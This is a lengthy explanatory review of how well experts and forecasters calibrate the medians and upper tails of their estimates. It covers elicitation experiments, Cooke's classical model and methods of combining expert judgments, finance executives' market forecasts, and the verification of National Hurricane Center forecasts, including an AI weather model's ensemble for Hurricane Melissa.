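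1. The lowest realistic value.
2. The highest realistic value.
3. A best guess.
4. The probability that the true value lies between the lowest and highest values.

In two studies, 45 epidemiologists and public health experts estimated disease rates, and in a third, 34 ecologists and biologists estimated populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, their 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, a shortfall of 11.9 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error from 3.5 to 20.3 points.

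Speirs-Bridge and colleagues call this a substantial improvement on previous studies, but those studies used different people and questions. Two of their own studies allow a fairer comparison, with a three-step version that gave experts the confidence level in advance. The four-step version probably did better, by 0.61 standard deviations, though the margin of error ran from 0.04 to 1.18, which barely excludes zero.

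When experts give intervals with different confidence levels, analysts have to convert them to a common level. Mandel and colleagues used a standard formula that multiplies each limit's distance from the best guess by the ratio of the target confidence to the stated confidence. Suppose an expert estimates storm damage with limits of 2 and 40, a best guess of 10, and 60% confidence. For an 80% interval, the ratio is 80/60, so the upper limit becomes 10 + 30 × 1.33, or 50, and the lower limit becomes 10 − 8 × 1.33, or about −0.7. Storm damage can't be negative, so analysts need to be careful when applying this formula to skewed quantities.

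Proportional stretching also widens the interval too little if the expert's beliefs are normally distributed. Going from 60% to 80% confidence requires multiplying the width by 1.52, not 1.33, and going from 50% to 90% requires multiplying it by 2.44, not 1.8. An analyst who uses the formula to get a 95th percentile from a moderate interval would produce an overprecise tail estimate even if the expert was not overprecise.

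An analyst could also widen everyone's intervals by a set factor. The blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* includes the sceptical view that no mathematical correction will work consistently because the problem is psychological. The early experiments support this view. The factor needed for the 1st and 99th percentiles ranged from about 1.4 to 3.2 across groups, so a factor that worked for one group would have failed for another. A fixed correction might still be better than none if the analyst had a record of the same people answering similar questions.

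### Whether limits should come before the best guess

Designers of the four-step method and similar procedures ask for the limits first, partly to stop people from anchoring on a best guess and partly because they hope that considering extreme cases will improve that guess. Mandel and colleagues tested this second idea, a version of the elicitation claim, by randomly assigning people to give their best guess either before or after the limits and confidence rating. Each person answered 18 questions whose answers were percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head.

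| Experiment (people analysed) | Best guess given | Average error of best guess, in points | Average width of stated interval, in points | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (179) | First | 22.1 | 42.0 | 62.4% |
| 1a | Last | 20.5 | 42.7 | 67.6% |
| 1b (217) | First | 21.6 | 43.6 | 67.5% |
| 1b | Last | 19.7 | 41.4 | 67.1% |
| 2 (154) | First | 21.5 | 38.6 | 60.5% |
| 2 | Last | 20.1 | 41.9 | 64.3% |

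Starting with a best guess had no reliable effect on the width or coverage of the intervals, which counts against anchoring as the main cause of overprecision. In *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991), Block and Harper had found that writing down a best guess first improved calibration, the opposite of what anchoring predicts. Selvidge's students had also done better when they started from the middle.

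The proportional formula cannot explain much of the remaining overprecision in these experiments. Participants' average confidence was already about 74%, so converting their intervals to 80% widened them only slightly.

Mandel and colleagues doubted that giving the best guess last made it more accurate, because only one of nine comparisons was statistically significant. But all nine comparisons (three types of question in each of three experiments) favoured giving it last. Weighting each experiment by its precision gives an overall reduction in error of about 1.7 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.7 to 2.7), or about 8% of the average error. Chance would not easily explain a reduction this large.

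The result offers only modest support for the claim that thinking about extremes first improves the middle of a forecast. The researchers excluded more than a third of otherwise eligible participants because too many of their answers were missing or inconsistent, such as a best guess outside the limits. If the two question orders led different kinds of people to make such mistakes, the remaining groups were not strictly comparable. The design also does not isolate the effect of asking about the upper tail, since everyone stated both limits.

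Other attempts to make people consider more possibilities have had mixed results. Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, describe an experiment by Ferretti and colleagues in which people saw and had to consider values outside their first range. This widened their ranges only slightly. Offering bets on the ranges also had little effect on their width, but it improved the best estimates.

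Welsh and Begg's own method has people choose between values instead of asking them for numbers directly. A computer starts from a range that is deliberately much too wide, picks two values from it at random, and asks which is closer to the truth and how confident the person is. After many choices, it constructs a range from the values the person has not ruled out. In four experiments comparing it with eight direct methods, this method greatly reduced overprecision and gave more accurate best guesses. It combines wide starting ranges, relative judgments and repeated questions, so its success cannot be attributed to attention to the tails alone.

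### Fixed values or fixed probabilities

Asking for the probability of a fixed bin or threshold usually produces less overprecision than asking for a value at a fixed probability. Work by Juslin and others on judging ready-made intervals supports this, as does most of the evidence on bins. Winman, Hansson and Juslin turned the idea into a procedure, which Haran and colleagues describe. The researcher shows an interval, and the participant states the probability that it contains the true value. The next interval is narrower if that probability is above the target and wider if it is below, and this continues until the stated probability matches the target.

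The final intervals were better calibrated than intervals people stated directly, but the improvement disappeared when the same people went back to stating ordinary intervals. Welsh and Begg add that judging intervals still leaves some overprecision, and that Ferretti and colleagues found little benefit when people produced a range and then judged it.

A researcher could find an upper quantile in a similar way by asking about thresholds. Suppose the storm forecaster puts the chance of damage above 50 at 12% and above 100 at 4%. A log-normal curve through these two points has a 95th percentile of about 88. The forecaster doesn't have to estimate that percentile herself, but the result depends partly on the thresholds the researcher chose and on the assumed curve.

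Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) compared the two directions of questioning more directly in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*. In one method, a wheel showed a fixed chance, and the researchers used people's choices to find the value of the quantity that matched it. In the other, the value stayed fixed, and they used the choices to find its probability. The fixed-value method was slightly but consistently better on several measures, including the accuracy of the estimated quantiles and the logical ordering of the answers. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

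*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports more consistent accuracy scores for quantile forecasts than for bin probabilities. When people answered the same forms again later in the study, with the two formats swapped between forms, the correlation between their first and last accuracy scores was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for bins. Accuracy in intervening surveys explained 66% of the variation in quantile accuracy and 17% of the variation in bin accuracy. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because the two formats used different scores and simulations in the study showed that bin scores bunch together when outcomes are unsurprising. This result is about measuring skill, so it does not contradict the evidence that bins or thresholds give better-calibrated answers.

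Another alternative is to ask for several point predictions of the same quantity. Eyting and Schmidt (2020) did this in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, paying people under different linear incentives, on the same principle as pinball loss. Participants never had to state a probability, and they found the task faster and easier than assigning probabilities to bins. That ease is useful in a survey, but it isn't evidence that the predictions are well calibrated.

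### What a fair comparison would measure

None of these experiments compares people who give only an upper quantile with people who give only a median or a mean. Teigen and Jørgensen's upper-limit group comes closest, but they compared it with people who gave ranges. The laboratory evidence therefore cannot show that a survey would get better answers by asking for a 95th percentile instead of a best guess.

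A fair experiment would randomly assign people to state only a median, only a mean, only a 95th percentile, or both a median and a 95th percentile, in either order. Comparing the median-only group with the group that gave the 95th percentile first would test whether thinking about the upper tail improves the median estimate. Comparing 95th percentile estimates from people who did and did not also state a median would show whether asking for the median makes the tail estimates better or worse.

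Testing the accuracy claim requires quantities whose correct quantiles the researcher knows, so that errors at the median and the 95th percentile can be compared directly. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) used such a task in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*. Their participants watched a sample of numbers flash on a screen and predicted what a future sample from the same source would look like. One group answered direct questions about its extremes, median and other quantiles, while another drew a histogram. The histograms gave more accurate answers on ten different measures.

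Even then, equal errors would not mean equal skill, because a 95th percentile is usually harder to estimate from a sample than a median. The researcher should compare people's errors with those of a statistician who calculates each quantile from the same sample. Otherwise, people may seem better at judging medians only because medians are easier to estimate.

The instructions would also have to explain what a median and a mean are. *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions* cites work by Kröger and Pierrot in which people asked for a mean or median sometimes reported the most likely value instead. For the storm forecaster with *σ* = 1, the most likely value is about 3.7, while her median is 10 and her mean is 16.5. If she reported 3.7 as her median, about 84% of outcomes would exceed it, and she would look badly miscalibrated even though her beliefs were sound. People have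 no similarly familiar value to report in place of a 95th percentile, so an experiment with unclear instructions could make 95th percentiles look better calibrated than medians for that reason alone.

Finally, the experiment would need to distinguish better judgment from a general upward shift. If one way of asking raised everyone's 95th percentile by half, the exceedance rate would fall, but multiplying the other group's answers by 1.5 would also lower it. The researcher could test whether the new way of asking did more than this by choosing the multiplier on one set of questions and comparing pinball losses on another. The experiment would also need many different quantities, because answers to the same question are not independent tests.

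## Records of working experts

Few participants in laboratory experiments estimate quantities for a living, so records of working experts are a useful supplement. One large collection includes both medians and extreme quantiles, which allows a comparison of the same experts' estimates of the centre and the tails.

### Cooke's classical model

The collection comes from the classical model, a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke introduced in the late 1980s. Experts give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the quantities a client wants to know about, such as future ice loss. They do the same for about ten calibration questions from their field, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. The analyst weights the experts by their results on these questions.

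The weights depend on two measures, which Nane and Cooke (2024) explain in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*. The first, statistical accuracy, is a test of calibration. An expert's percentiles divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of true values. If *p* stands for these shares, *s* for the actual shares and *n* for the number of questions, the test statistic is

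2*n* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*).

Statistical accuracy is the approximate probability that a calibrated expert would get a statistic at least as large as the one observed by chance alone. The table shows it for three invented experts who each answered ten questions.

| Below 5th percentile | 5th percentile to median | Median to 95th percentile | Above 95th percentile | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
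| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The second expert's medians were too high on eight questions out of ten. The third expert's medians were perfectly balanced, but this expert scores far worse than the second because six true values fell outside the 90% intervals. The weights therefore depend heavily on the tails.

The second measure, informativeness, is higher when an expert's distributions are more concentrated. An expert's weight is the product of the two measures, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cutoff. Statistical accuracy can differ between experts by a factor of hundreds, but informativeness usually differs much less, so it mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated.

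### Medians and tails in the same answers

Nane and Cooke analysed 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies conducted since 2006, on subjects including volcanoes, ice sheets and foodborne disease. Their chart of where the true values fell shows concentrations at very low and very high percentiles, the usual sign of overprecision. They give individual results for only one panel, in which 20 ice-sheet experts answered 16 calibration questions. Counting those 320 results gives the share in each band:

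| Position of the true value | Share if calibrated | Actual number | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 5% | 67 | 21% |
| 5th percentile to median | 45% | 103 | 32% |
| Exactly at the median | about 0% | 4 | 1% |
| Median to 95th percentile | 45% | 85 | 27% |
| Above the 95th percentile | 5% | 61 | 19% |

About 46% of true values were above the experts' medians, close to the correct 50%. But 19% were above their 95th percentiles, nearly four times the correct 5%. (The share would be 24% if it included 16 values that equaled the 95th percentile to three decimal places.) The 95th percentiles were therefore worse calibrated than the medians, both in percentage points and as a ratio.

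The medians look good partly because errors on different questions cancelled out. On one question, 19 of the 20 medians were too high. On two others, which produced 29 of the 61 exceedances, all 20 were too low. Nane and Cooke calculate that differences between questions explain 55% of the variation in where the true values fell, and differences between experts less than 2%. The 320 results are therefore closer to 16 independent tests than to 320, and another set of questions could have made the medians look much worse.

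Most experts in the whole database were poorly calibrated. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) reports that only 140 of 530 experts (26%) would pass the test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level.

Experts with accurate medians were only slightly more likely to be well calibrated, so accurate medians are weak evidence that an expert's 95th percentile can be trusted. Nane and Cooke found a rank correlation of −0.25 between the average percentage error of an expert's medians and the expert's statistical accuracy. Of the experts with the smallest percentage error in each panel, half would fail the calibration test even at the 2% level.

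### Finance chiefs and the stock market

The experts in Cooke's database answered many questions once, whereas *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) studied many people's answers to the same question, asked repeatedly over ten years. In its 40 quarterly surveys, from June 2001 to March 2011, senior finance executives, mostly chief financial officers of US companies, forecast the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. They gave an expected return, a low value that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding.

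The 13,346 resulting intervals should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but did so 36% of the time. The next table also groups the surveys by the VIX, an index of expected market volatility based on option prices.

| Surveys | Below the 10th percentile (10% if calibrated) | Inside the interval (80%) | Above the 90th percentile (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
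| June 2003 to November 2006, a calm period | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
| VIX above its median | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |
| VIX below its median | 19.1% | 51.0% | 29.9% |

Misses at the lower end were concentrated in turbulent periods and were rarer than they should have been in the calm period. In every row, misses at the upper end were about three times as frequent as they should have been. Crashes therefore explain many of the low misses but not the overprecision as a whole.

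The executives could have done better by looking up past returns. Their average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of one-year returns between 1950 and 2011 covered 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of their intervals were wider than that. Better knowledge of the market might have justified narrower intervals, but Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that the executives' expected returns predicted actual returns.

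The executives also did not seem to learn from experience. The researchers converted each interval into an implied volatility and compared answers that the same person gave at least a year apart. If a person's implied volatility was below the VIX the first time, there was a 98% chance that it would be below the VIX the next time too.

Only 5% to 8% of the executives contacted usually responded to the survey, and the one-year forecast periods overlapped, so the thousands of forecasts cover only about a decade of market history. The hit rate is still far below 80% after allowing for the overlap, which gives it a standard error of 7.8 percentage points. The survey also can't be used to compare tail estimates with median estimates, because it asked for an expected return, not a median.

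### Averaging quantiles or probabilities

A client who consults several experts usually wants one combined forecast. The simplest method averages the experts' 5th percentiles, medians and 95th percentiles separately. The alternative is to average the probabilities the experts give each range of values, then read the percentiles from the combined distribution.

Suppose two experts forecast storm damage in millions of dollars with normal distributions of the same width but different centres:

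| Forecast | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Expert B | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Average of quantiles | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Average of probabilities | about 12 | 30 | about 48 |

Averaging the two experts' probabilities and averaging their quantiles both give a median of 30, but different tails. Expert A thinks damage above 40 is almost impossible, while Expert B gives it a 50% chance, so the average probability is about 25%. Averaging the quantiles puts the 95th percentile at 40, which implies only a 5% chance.

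The difference arises because averaging quantiles ignores how far apart the experts' forecasts are. Cooke proves that the variance of the quantile average is never more than the average of the experts' own variances. Averaging probabilities gives a variance equal to that average plus the variance of the experts' means, so disagreement widens the combined forecast. In an extreme case from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), two experts give 90% intervals of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11, and averaging their quantiles gives 5 to 6, a range that neither considered likely.

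Cooke compared the methods on the 49 studies, using the same test of statistical accuracy as for individual experts:

| Method | Studies that fail at the 5% level | Studies that fail at the 0.1% level | Average informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average of quantiles | 28 | 15 | 1.03 |
| Performance-weighted average of probabilities | 3 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Equal average of probabilities | 2 | 1 | 0.49 |

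A perfectly calibrated method would fail in two or three of the 49 studies at the 5% level by chance. Both ways of averaging probabilities came close to this, while averaging quantiles failed in more than half of the studies. Quantile averages were about twice as informative as equal averages of probabilities, so their intervals were roughly half as wide, but those intervals were often too narrow. Cooke still recommends averaging quantiles for interpolation, such as estimating how widely a pollutant spreads at 15 km from forecasts for 10 km and 20 km, because the difference between those forecasts does not represent disagreement.

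For skewed quantities, the method also affects the central estimate. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, and the true number was 200. A few very high answers pulled the average of their medians up to 533, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200. Across 570 questions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging experts' medians typically produced errors 46% larger than averaging their probabilities with equal weights and taking the median of the result. Cooke (2026) adds in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that the errors of experts' point forecasts are so heavy-tailed that consulting more experts can make the average worse. Asking experts for their uncertainty can therefore improve the group's central estimate even if it doesn't change anyone's own median.

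The results for performance weighting are inflated because the same questions set the weights and tested the forecasts. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) similarly objects that an earlier comparison judged the methods by the same formula that sets the weights. Cooke and colleagues addressed the reuse of questions by setting weights on about 80% of them and testing the forecasts on the rest. Performance weighting had the higher combined score in 42 of 49 studies because its distributions were narrower, but its average statistical accuracy was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. An equal average of probabilities is therefore a sensible default for a client whose main concern is a calibrated 95th percentile.

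### Rules for combining intervals

Averaging probabilities requires a full distribution from each expert, but many surveys collect only a lower and an upper limit. Park and Budescu tested several rules for combining such intervals:

- Average all the lower limits and all the upper limits.
- Take the median of each set of limits, a rule also common in AI forecasting tournaments.
- Take the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit, known as enveloping.
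- Take the lower quartile of the lower limits and the upper quartile of the upper limits.
- Treat each interval as a normal distribution and average the probabilities.

They applied these rules to groups of different sizes drawn from existing data. In the first dataset, 33 traders at a German bank and 62 students had given 90% intervals for 20 quantities. Individual intervals contained the true value 33% of the time on general knowledge and 22% on economics and finance. Taking the average or median of the limits still gave intervals that were far too narrow, however large the group was. Enveloping gave intervals that were too wide, containing the true value nearly 100% of the time. The quartile rule fell between these extremes. Averaging probabilities worked well on one set of questions but gave intervals that were too wide on the other.

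The quartile rule did best on a second dataset of 80% intervals, with a hit rate of 81.5% for groups of eight. No rule based on averages or medians, including the average of probabilities, exceeded 65%. Combining distributions therefore does not reliably correct a mistake that most members of a group make.

The ranking changed on a third dataset, in which business students forecast share prices. Their individual 90% intervals contained the actual price 82% of the time. With groups of four or more, the quartile rule and the average of probabilities both produced hit rates above 90%, and the median rule worked best. The right rule depends on how overprecise the individuals are, which an analyst can't know without a record of their answers to similar questions. The tests also combine misses above and below the interval, so they don't show which rule gives the best upper limit.

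### Selected panels and short question sets

Ten calibration questions are enough to identify a badly overprecise expert, but too few to check a 95th percentile. If the true value exceeds an expert's 95th percentile 10% of the time, twice as often as it should, there is still a 35% chance that this never happens in ten questions. Passing the test of statistical accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an individual or combined forecast has a good upper tail.

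Related questions provide even less information, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this. The choice of test also matters. In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) found that five tests behaved differently on the 49 studies.

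Researchers disagree about how much a short test reveals about an expert. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) found significant differences in overprecision between experts, between studies and between questions in about 5,000 intervals from an earlier version of Cooke's database. But *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations* (Lin and Wang, 2008) found that experts varied less than questions did, and concluded that screening experts with calibration questions might achieve little.

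Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts were just noise. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. This is strong evidence that some experts in a panel did consistently better than others across the calibration questions. But an expert who was tired or careless throughout the session would also do consistently badly, so shuffling can't show that the differences would hold on another day or in another subject.

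Organisers choose panel members for their credentials rather than at random, and analysts choose calibration questions that have known answers. The quantities that clients care about may be much harder to estimate, especially if they lie decades ahead or depend on conditions not yet observed. An expert's calibration on last year's measurements may therefore not carry over to a 95th percentile for the end of the century.

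## Hurricane forecasts checked against outcomes

The experts in Cooke's database usually answered one set of about ten calibration questions. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issue new forecasts every six hours while a storm is active and learn the outcome within days. Some NHC products give a central value and others describe a tail, so both kinds can be checked against the same storm.

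### What each product states

National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasters predict the position of a storm's centre and its maximum wind speed at eight lead times, from 12 to 120 hours. According to the NHC's *Forecast Verification* page, after the season they compare these predictions with a "best track", their reconstruction of each storm from all the available data. Other products describe the uncertainty around the predictions.

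| Product | What it states | Part of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Official track and wind forecast | One position and one maximum wind speed for each lead time | Central value |
| Track cone | Circles sized to contain two-thirds of past position errors | Central region |
| Wind-speed probabilities | Chance of winds of at least 34, 50 or 64 knots at a location | Probability of passing a fixed threshold |
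| Storm-surge height | Height that the water has a 10% chance of exceeding | 90th percentile |
| Genesis outlook | Chance that a disturbance becomes a tropical cyclone within two or seven days | Probability of an event |

A knot is about 1.15 miles per hour, and a storm becomes a hurricane when its winds reach 64 knots. The official wind forecast is closest to a median, because the National Hurricane Center (NHC) scores it by absolute error.

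The cone covers only the likely position of the storm's centre, though people often read it as the area at risk. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) currently defines the radius of each circle in the cone as the distance that contained two-thirds of official errors over the previous five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the radius is 39 nautical miles at one day, 95 at three days and 200 at five days. The centre should therefore fall outside a given circle about a third of the time. If errors were normally distributed and equally large in every direction, a circle containing 95% of them would be about 1.65 times as wide, with a radius of about 330 nautical miles at five days.

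DeMaria, Knaff and colleagues describe the simulation that produces the wind-speed probabilities in *Improvements to the Operational Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probability Model*. The simulation generates 1,000 possible storms by adding errors from the previous five years to the official track and wind forecast. It also varies the size of each storm. The probability of hurricane-force wind in a town is the share of the 1,000 storms that bring such wind there. Since 2010, the simulation has chosen among three sets of past track errors according to how uncertain the current forecast seems, judged mainly by how much the track models' forecasts differ. The team reran the 2010 and 2011 Atlantic forecasts without this feature and found that it had reduced the average squared error of the probabilities by 1% to 4% at lead times of a day or more.

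*Operational Storm Surge Forecasting at the National Hurricane Center* (Penny, Alaka and colleagues, 2023) describes the equivalent for storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore. The surge model simulates flooding from about 200 to 1,200 versions of the storm, which differ in track, forward speed, wind and size. Forecasters use the height that the flooding has a 10% chance of exceeding as a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for public flood maps and as a guide for surge warnings.

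### Central forecasts in 2025

The 2025 Atlantic season had only five hurricanes, but three of them reached Category 5, the top of the Saffir-Simpson scale, which starts at 137 knots. Cangialosi and colleagues report these average errors for the official forecasts:

| Lead time | Track error, 2025 (nautical miles) | Track error, 2020–24 | Wind error, 2025 (knots) | Wind error, 2020–24 | Wind bias, 2025 |
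|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 32.6 | 34.3 | 9.2 | 7.3 | +2.0 |
| 48 hours | 53.4 | 58.7 | 13.7 | 10.0 | +1.2 |
| 72 hours | 85.2 | 89.8 | 15.8 | 10.9 | −1.5 |
| 120 hours | 162.0 | 185.4 | 20.4 | 13.6 | −8.8 |

A negative bias means that storms were stronger than forecast. The forecasters' wind errors at five days were 50% above their recent average, but the season was unusually hard to predict. A simple statistical model that uses only past storm behaviour and the storm's recent course had errors 90% above its own average, so the forecasters' larger errors don't mean that they had become worse.

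The five-day track forecasts were also biased, placing storms an average of 120 nautical miles too far to the east-northeast, compared with a bias of 11 nautical miles in the previous five years. Only 64 five-day forecasts were checked against outcomes, and successive forecasts for one storm tend to share the same error, so a few storms could have produced most of this bias.

Over the five years to 2025, average track errors were larger than median track errors at every lead time because a few forecasts went badly wrong. Wind errors became more lopsided at longer lead times, with more large underestimates than large overestimates.

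### Centre and upper tail in the same season

The published averages allow a rough comparison of the centre and the upper tail. Suppose an analyst had treated each 2025 Atlantic wind forecast as the median of a normal distribution, with a spread that matched the average error in 2020–24. If the 2025 errors were also normally distributed, their average size and bias imply the following results:

| Lead time | Outcomes above the median (50% if calibrated) | Outcomes above the 95th percentile (5% if calibrated) |
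|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 43% | 7% |
| 48 hours | 47% | 10% |
| 72 hours | 53% | 14% |
| 120 hours | 64% | 21% |

At three days, the median would have been nearly calibrated, but almost three times as many storms as expected would have exceeded the 95th percentile, because the spread based on past errors was too narrow for such a difficult season. At five days, the rates of exceeding the median and the 95th percentile would both have been about 15 percentage points too high.

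The spread was too wide in the eastern North Pacific that same year, because storms there were easier to predict than usual. The average wind error at three days fell from 15.5 knots to 10.5, and the same calculation implies that fewer than 1% of outcomes would have exceeded the 95th percentile. A spread based on five years of errors can therefore be about right over many seasons but too narrow in hard seasons and too wide in easy ones.

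These figures are only estimates. The real errors were not exactly normally distributed, and the NHC's own probability products, unlike the analyst's simple method, adjust the spread to the storm.

### How reliable the wind probabilities are

DeMaria and colleagues compared wind-speed probabilities from 2008 to 2011 with the best tracks. With the Atlantic and Pacific combined, observed frequencies matched the stated probabilities almost perfectly for all three wind thresholds. This was partly because errors cancelled out, as the probabilities were generally too high in the eastern and central North Pacific and too low in the western North Pacific.

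In the Atlantic, the probabilities of 34-knot and 50-knot winds had very little bias, but those of 64-knot winds were somewhat too high. The official wind forecasts were slightly too high at longer lead times, usually by less than 5%. The simulation magnified this error because it gives a storm with 63-knot winds no area of hurricane-force wind, but gives one with 64-knot winds an area of typical size. A small error in the central forecast can cause a larger error in the probability of passing a high threshold.

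The same simulation gives the probability that a storm will be a hurricane at a particular time. In the Atlantic, stated probabilities differed from observed frequencies by about 4 percentage points on average. They tended to be too close to 50%, so the forecasts were underconfident, whereas laboratory subjects who state overly narrow ranges are overconfident.

No comparable result exists for the strongest hurricanes. Even with four seasons of data, DeMaria and colleagues had too few forecasts to check the probabilities of individual Saffir-Simpson categories. In *Verification of the National Weather Service Tropical Cyclone Intensity Probabilities*, Brennan, Brown and colleagues also had too few forecasts from the 2008 and 2009 seasons. Even for Atlantic hurricanes of any strength, only two of their 12-hour forecasts gave a probability of about 50%. The evidence therefore supports the calibration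 of hurricane probabilities in general, but there is little evidence on the probability of a Category 5 storm.

### How reliable the surge probabilities are

Hurricane Laura in 2020 shows how a tail forecast can be useful when the central forecast is wrong. About 42 hours before landfall, the official forecast was for Laura to come ashore near the border between Texas and Louisiana with winds of 100 knots. It landed about 30 nautical miles further east, with winds of 130 knots. A surge simulation based only on the official track put the greatest danger west of the town of Cameron, but the worst flooding was mostly to the east. A map of surge heights with a 10% chance of being exceeded showed more than 9 feet of water along a much longer stretch of coast, including the area that suffered most.

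A wide warning area will often include the worst-hit place, so Laura alone can't show that the surge probabilities are calibrated. Penny and colleagues reran three versions of the surge model for 25 storms from 2008 to 2020 and compared the results with peak water levels at tide gauges and temporary sensors. Sixty hours before landfall, all three versions tended to underestimate the probability of water rising above 6 feet and above 9 feet. The newest version, which the NHC adopted in 2021, was more reliable than the oldest because it predicted storm size better. It gave at least a 10% chance of water above 6 feet at 80% of the places where this happened, compared with 65% for the oldest version.

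The choice of gauges and storms could explain part of the shortfall. The team used tide gauges within about 300 km of the worst-hit areas, and all the storms made landfall or came close. Leaving out places and storms where little happened makes calibrated probabilities look too low, a mild form of the forecaster's dilemma.

But the sensors also missed some of the highest water, which makes the forecasts look better than they were. During Laura, the highest tide-gauge reading was 9.2 feet above the usual high-tide level, while surveyors later found high-water marks 17.1 feet above ground near Creole, Louisiana.

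The design of the surge model may also make its tail too thin. It represents uncertainty about wind speed with three versions of the storm, at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of past errors, weighted 30%, 40% and 30%. These three values have only about 80% of the standard deviation of the normal distribution they represent, and none of them represents the strongest few per cent of possible storms. The model also varies the storm's track and size, which adds spread, so the effect on surge heights is probably smaller than the effect on wind speeds.

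The study tested the forecast probabilities that water would exceed fixed heights. A more direct test of the worst-case map would count how often water rose above the height forecast to have a 10% chance of being exceeded.

### Probabilities that forecasters judge themselves

A computer calculates the wind and surge probabilities, so their calibration is weak evidence about human judgment. The genesis outlook is better evidence, because forecasters choose the probability, in steps of 10%, that a disturbance will develop.

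Cangialosi and colleagues checked 664 Atlantic outlooks from 2025. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, though slightly too low between 70% and 90%. The seven-day probabilities were too low between 10% and 30% and better calibrated above that. From 2023 to 2025, the seven-day probabilities were too low over most of the range. In the eastern North Pacific, the 2025 seven-day probabilities were too low from 10% to 80%.

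These errors are nearly all in the same direction, which suggests that forecasters underestimate how often disturbances develop, especially over a week. Overconfidence would instead make low probabilities too low and high probabilities too high. The sample is also smaller than the number of outlooks suggests, because forecasters issue four a day, so a disturbance they follow for a week accounts for 28 outlooks.

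### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 160 knots, tying the record for an Atlantic hurricane at landfall, according to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*. Five days earlier it had been a disorganised tropical storm with winds of 40 knots.

The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025), issued on the afternoon of 23 October, predicted 125-knot winds four and five days later. It also described an ensemble of 50 forecasts from a Google DeepMind AI model. All 50 showed at least a Category 3 hurricane, and many were stronger than the official forecast. By the next morning, all 50 showed at least Category 4, and the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 13* (2025) raised the official forecast of peak winds to 130 knots. Its predicted position for the storm four days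 later was 11 nautical miles from the actual one.

That evening, many models showed a weaker peak because they moved Melissa over or near Jamaica's mountains earlier. The forecasters expected it to stay at sea for at least three days, so they forecast a peak of 135 knots, at the high end of the models' range. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 15* (2025) also mentioned that Category 5 was possible. The center later gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall.

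These were very good central forecasts, but the outcome was still far into the upper tail. The average error of five-day wind forecasts in 2020–24 was 13.6 knots. If errors of that size were normally distributed around the forecast of 125 knots, the 95th percentile would be about 153 knots. The chance of Category 5 winds would be 24%, and the chance of 160 knots or more would be about 2%. The same calculation for the next morning's four-day forecast gives a 95th percentile of about 156 knots, and the actual wind exceeded both percentiles.

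A single storm can't show that a spread based on past errors is too narrow. Melissa is also famous because it was so extreme, and forecasters did less well with other storms that year. They made large errors as Humberto strengthened, predicted that Jerry would strengthen when it did not, and underestimated how quickly Erick would intensify before it reached Mexico.

If the 50-member ensemble were calibrated, the actual wind would exceed the strongest member's wind only about once in 51 forecasts. The agreement between members was good evidence against a weak storm, but 50 members are too few to show how likely a record-breaking one was.

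### AI models and average errors

NHC forecasters first used AI models in their daily work in 2025. DeepMind's hurricane model was trained on global weather data and about 45 years of storm records, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). Most older models instead solve physical equations for the atmosphere. The table gives average Atlantic errors for the storms for which every model was available.

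| Forecast | Track error, 48 hours (nautical miles) | Track error, 120 hours | Wind error, 48 hours (knots) | Wind error, 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official NHC forecast | 49.2 | 168.5 | 13.1 | 20.4 |
| DeepMind ensemble average | 41.4 | 173.1 | 12.3 | 21.9 |
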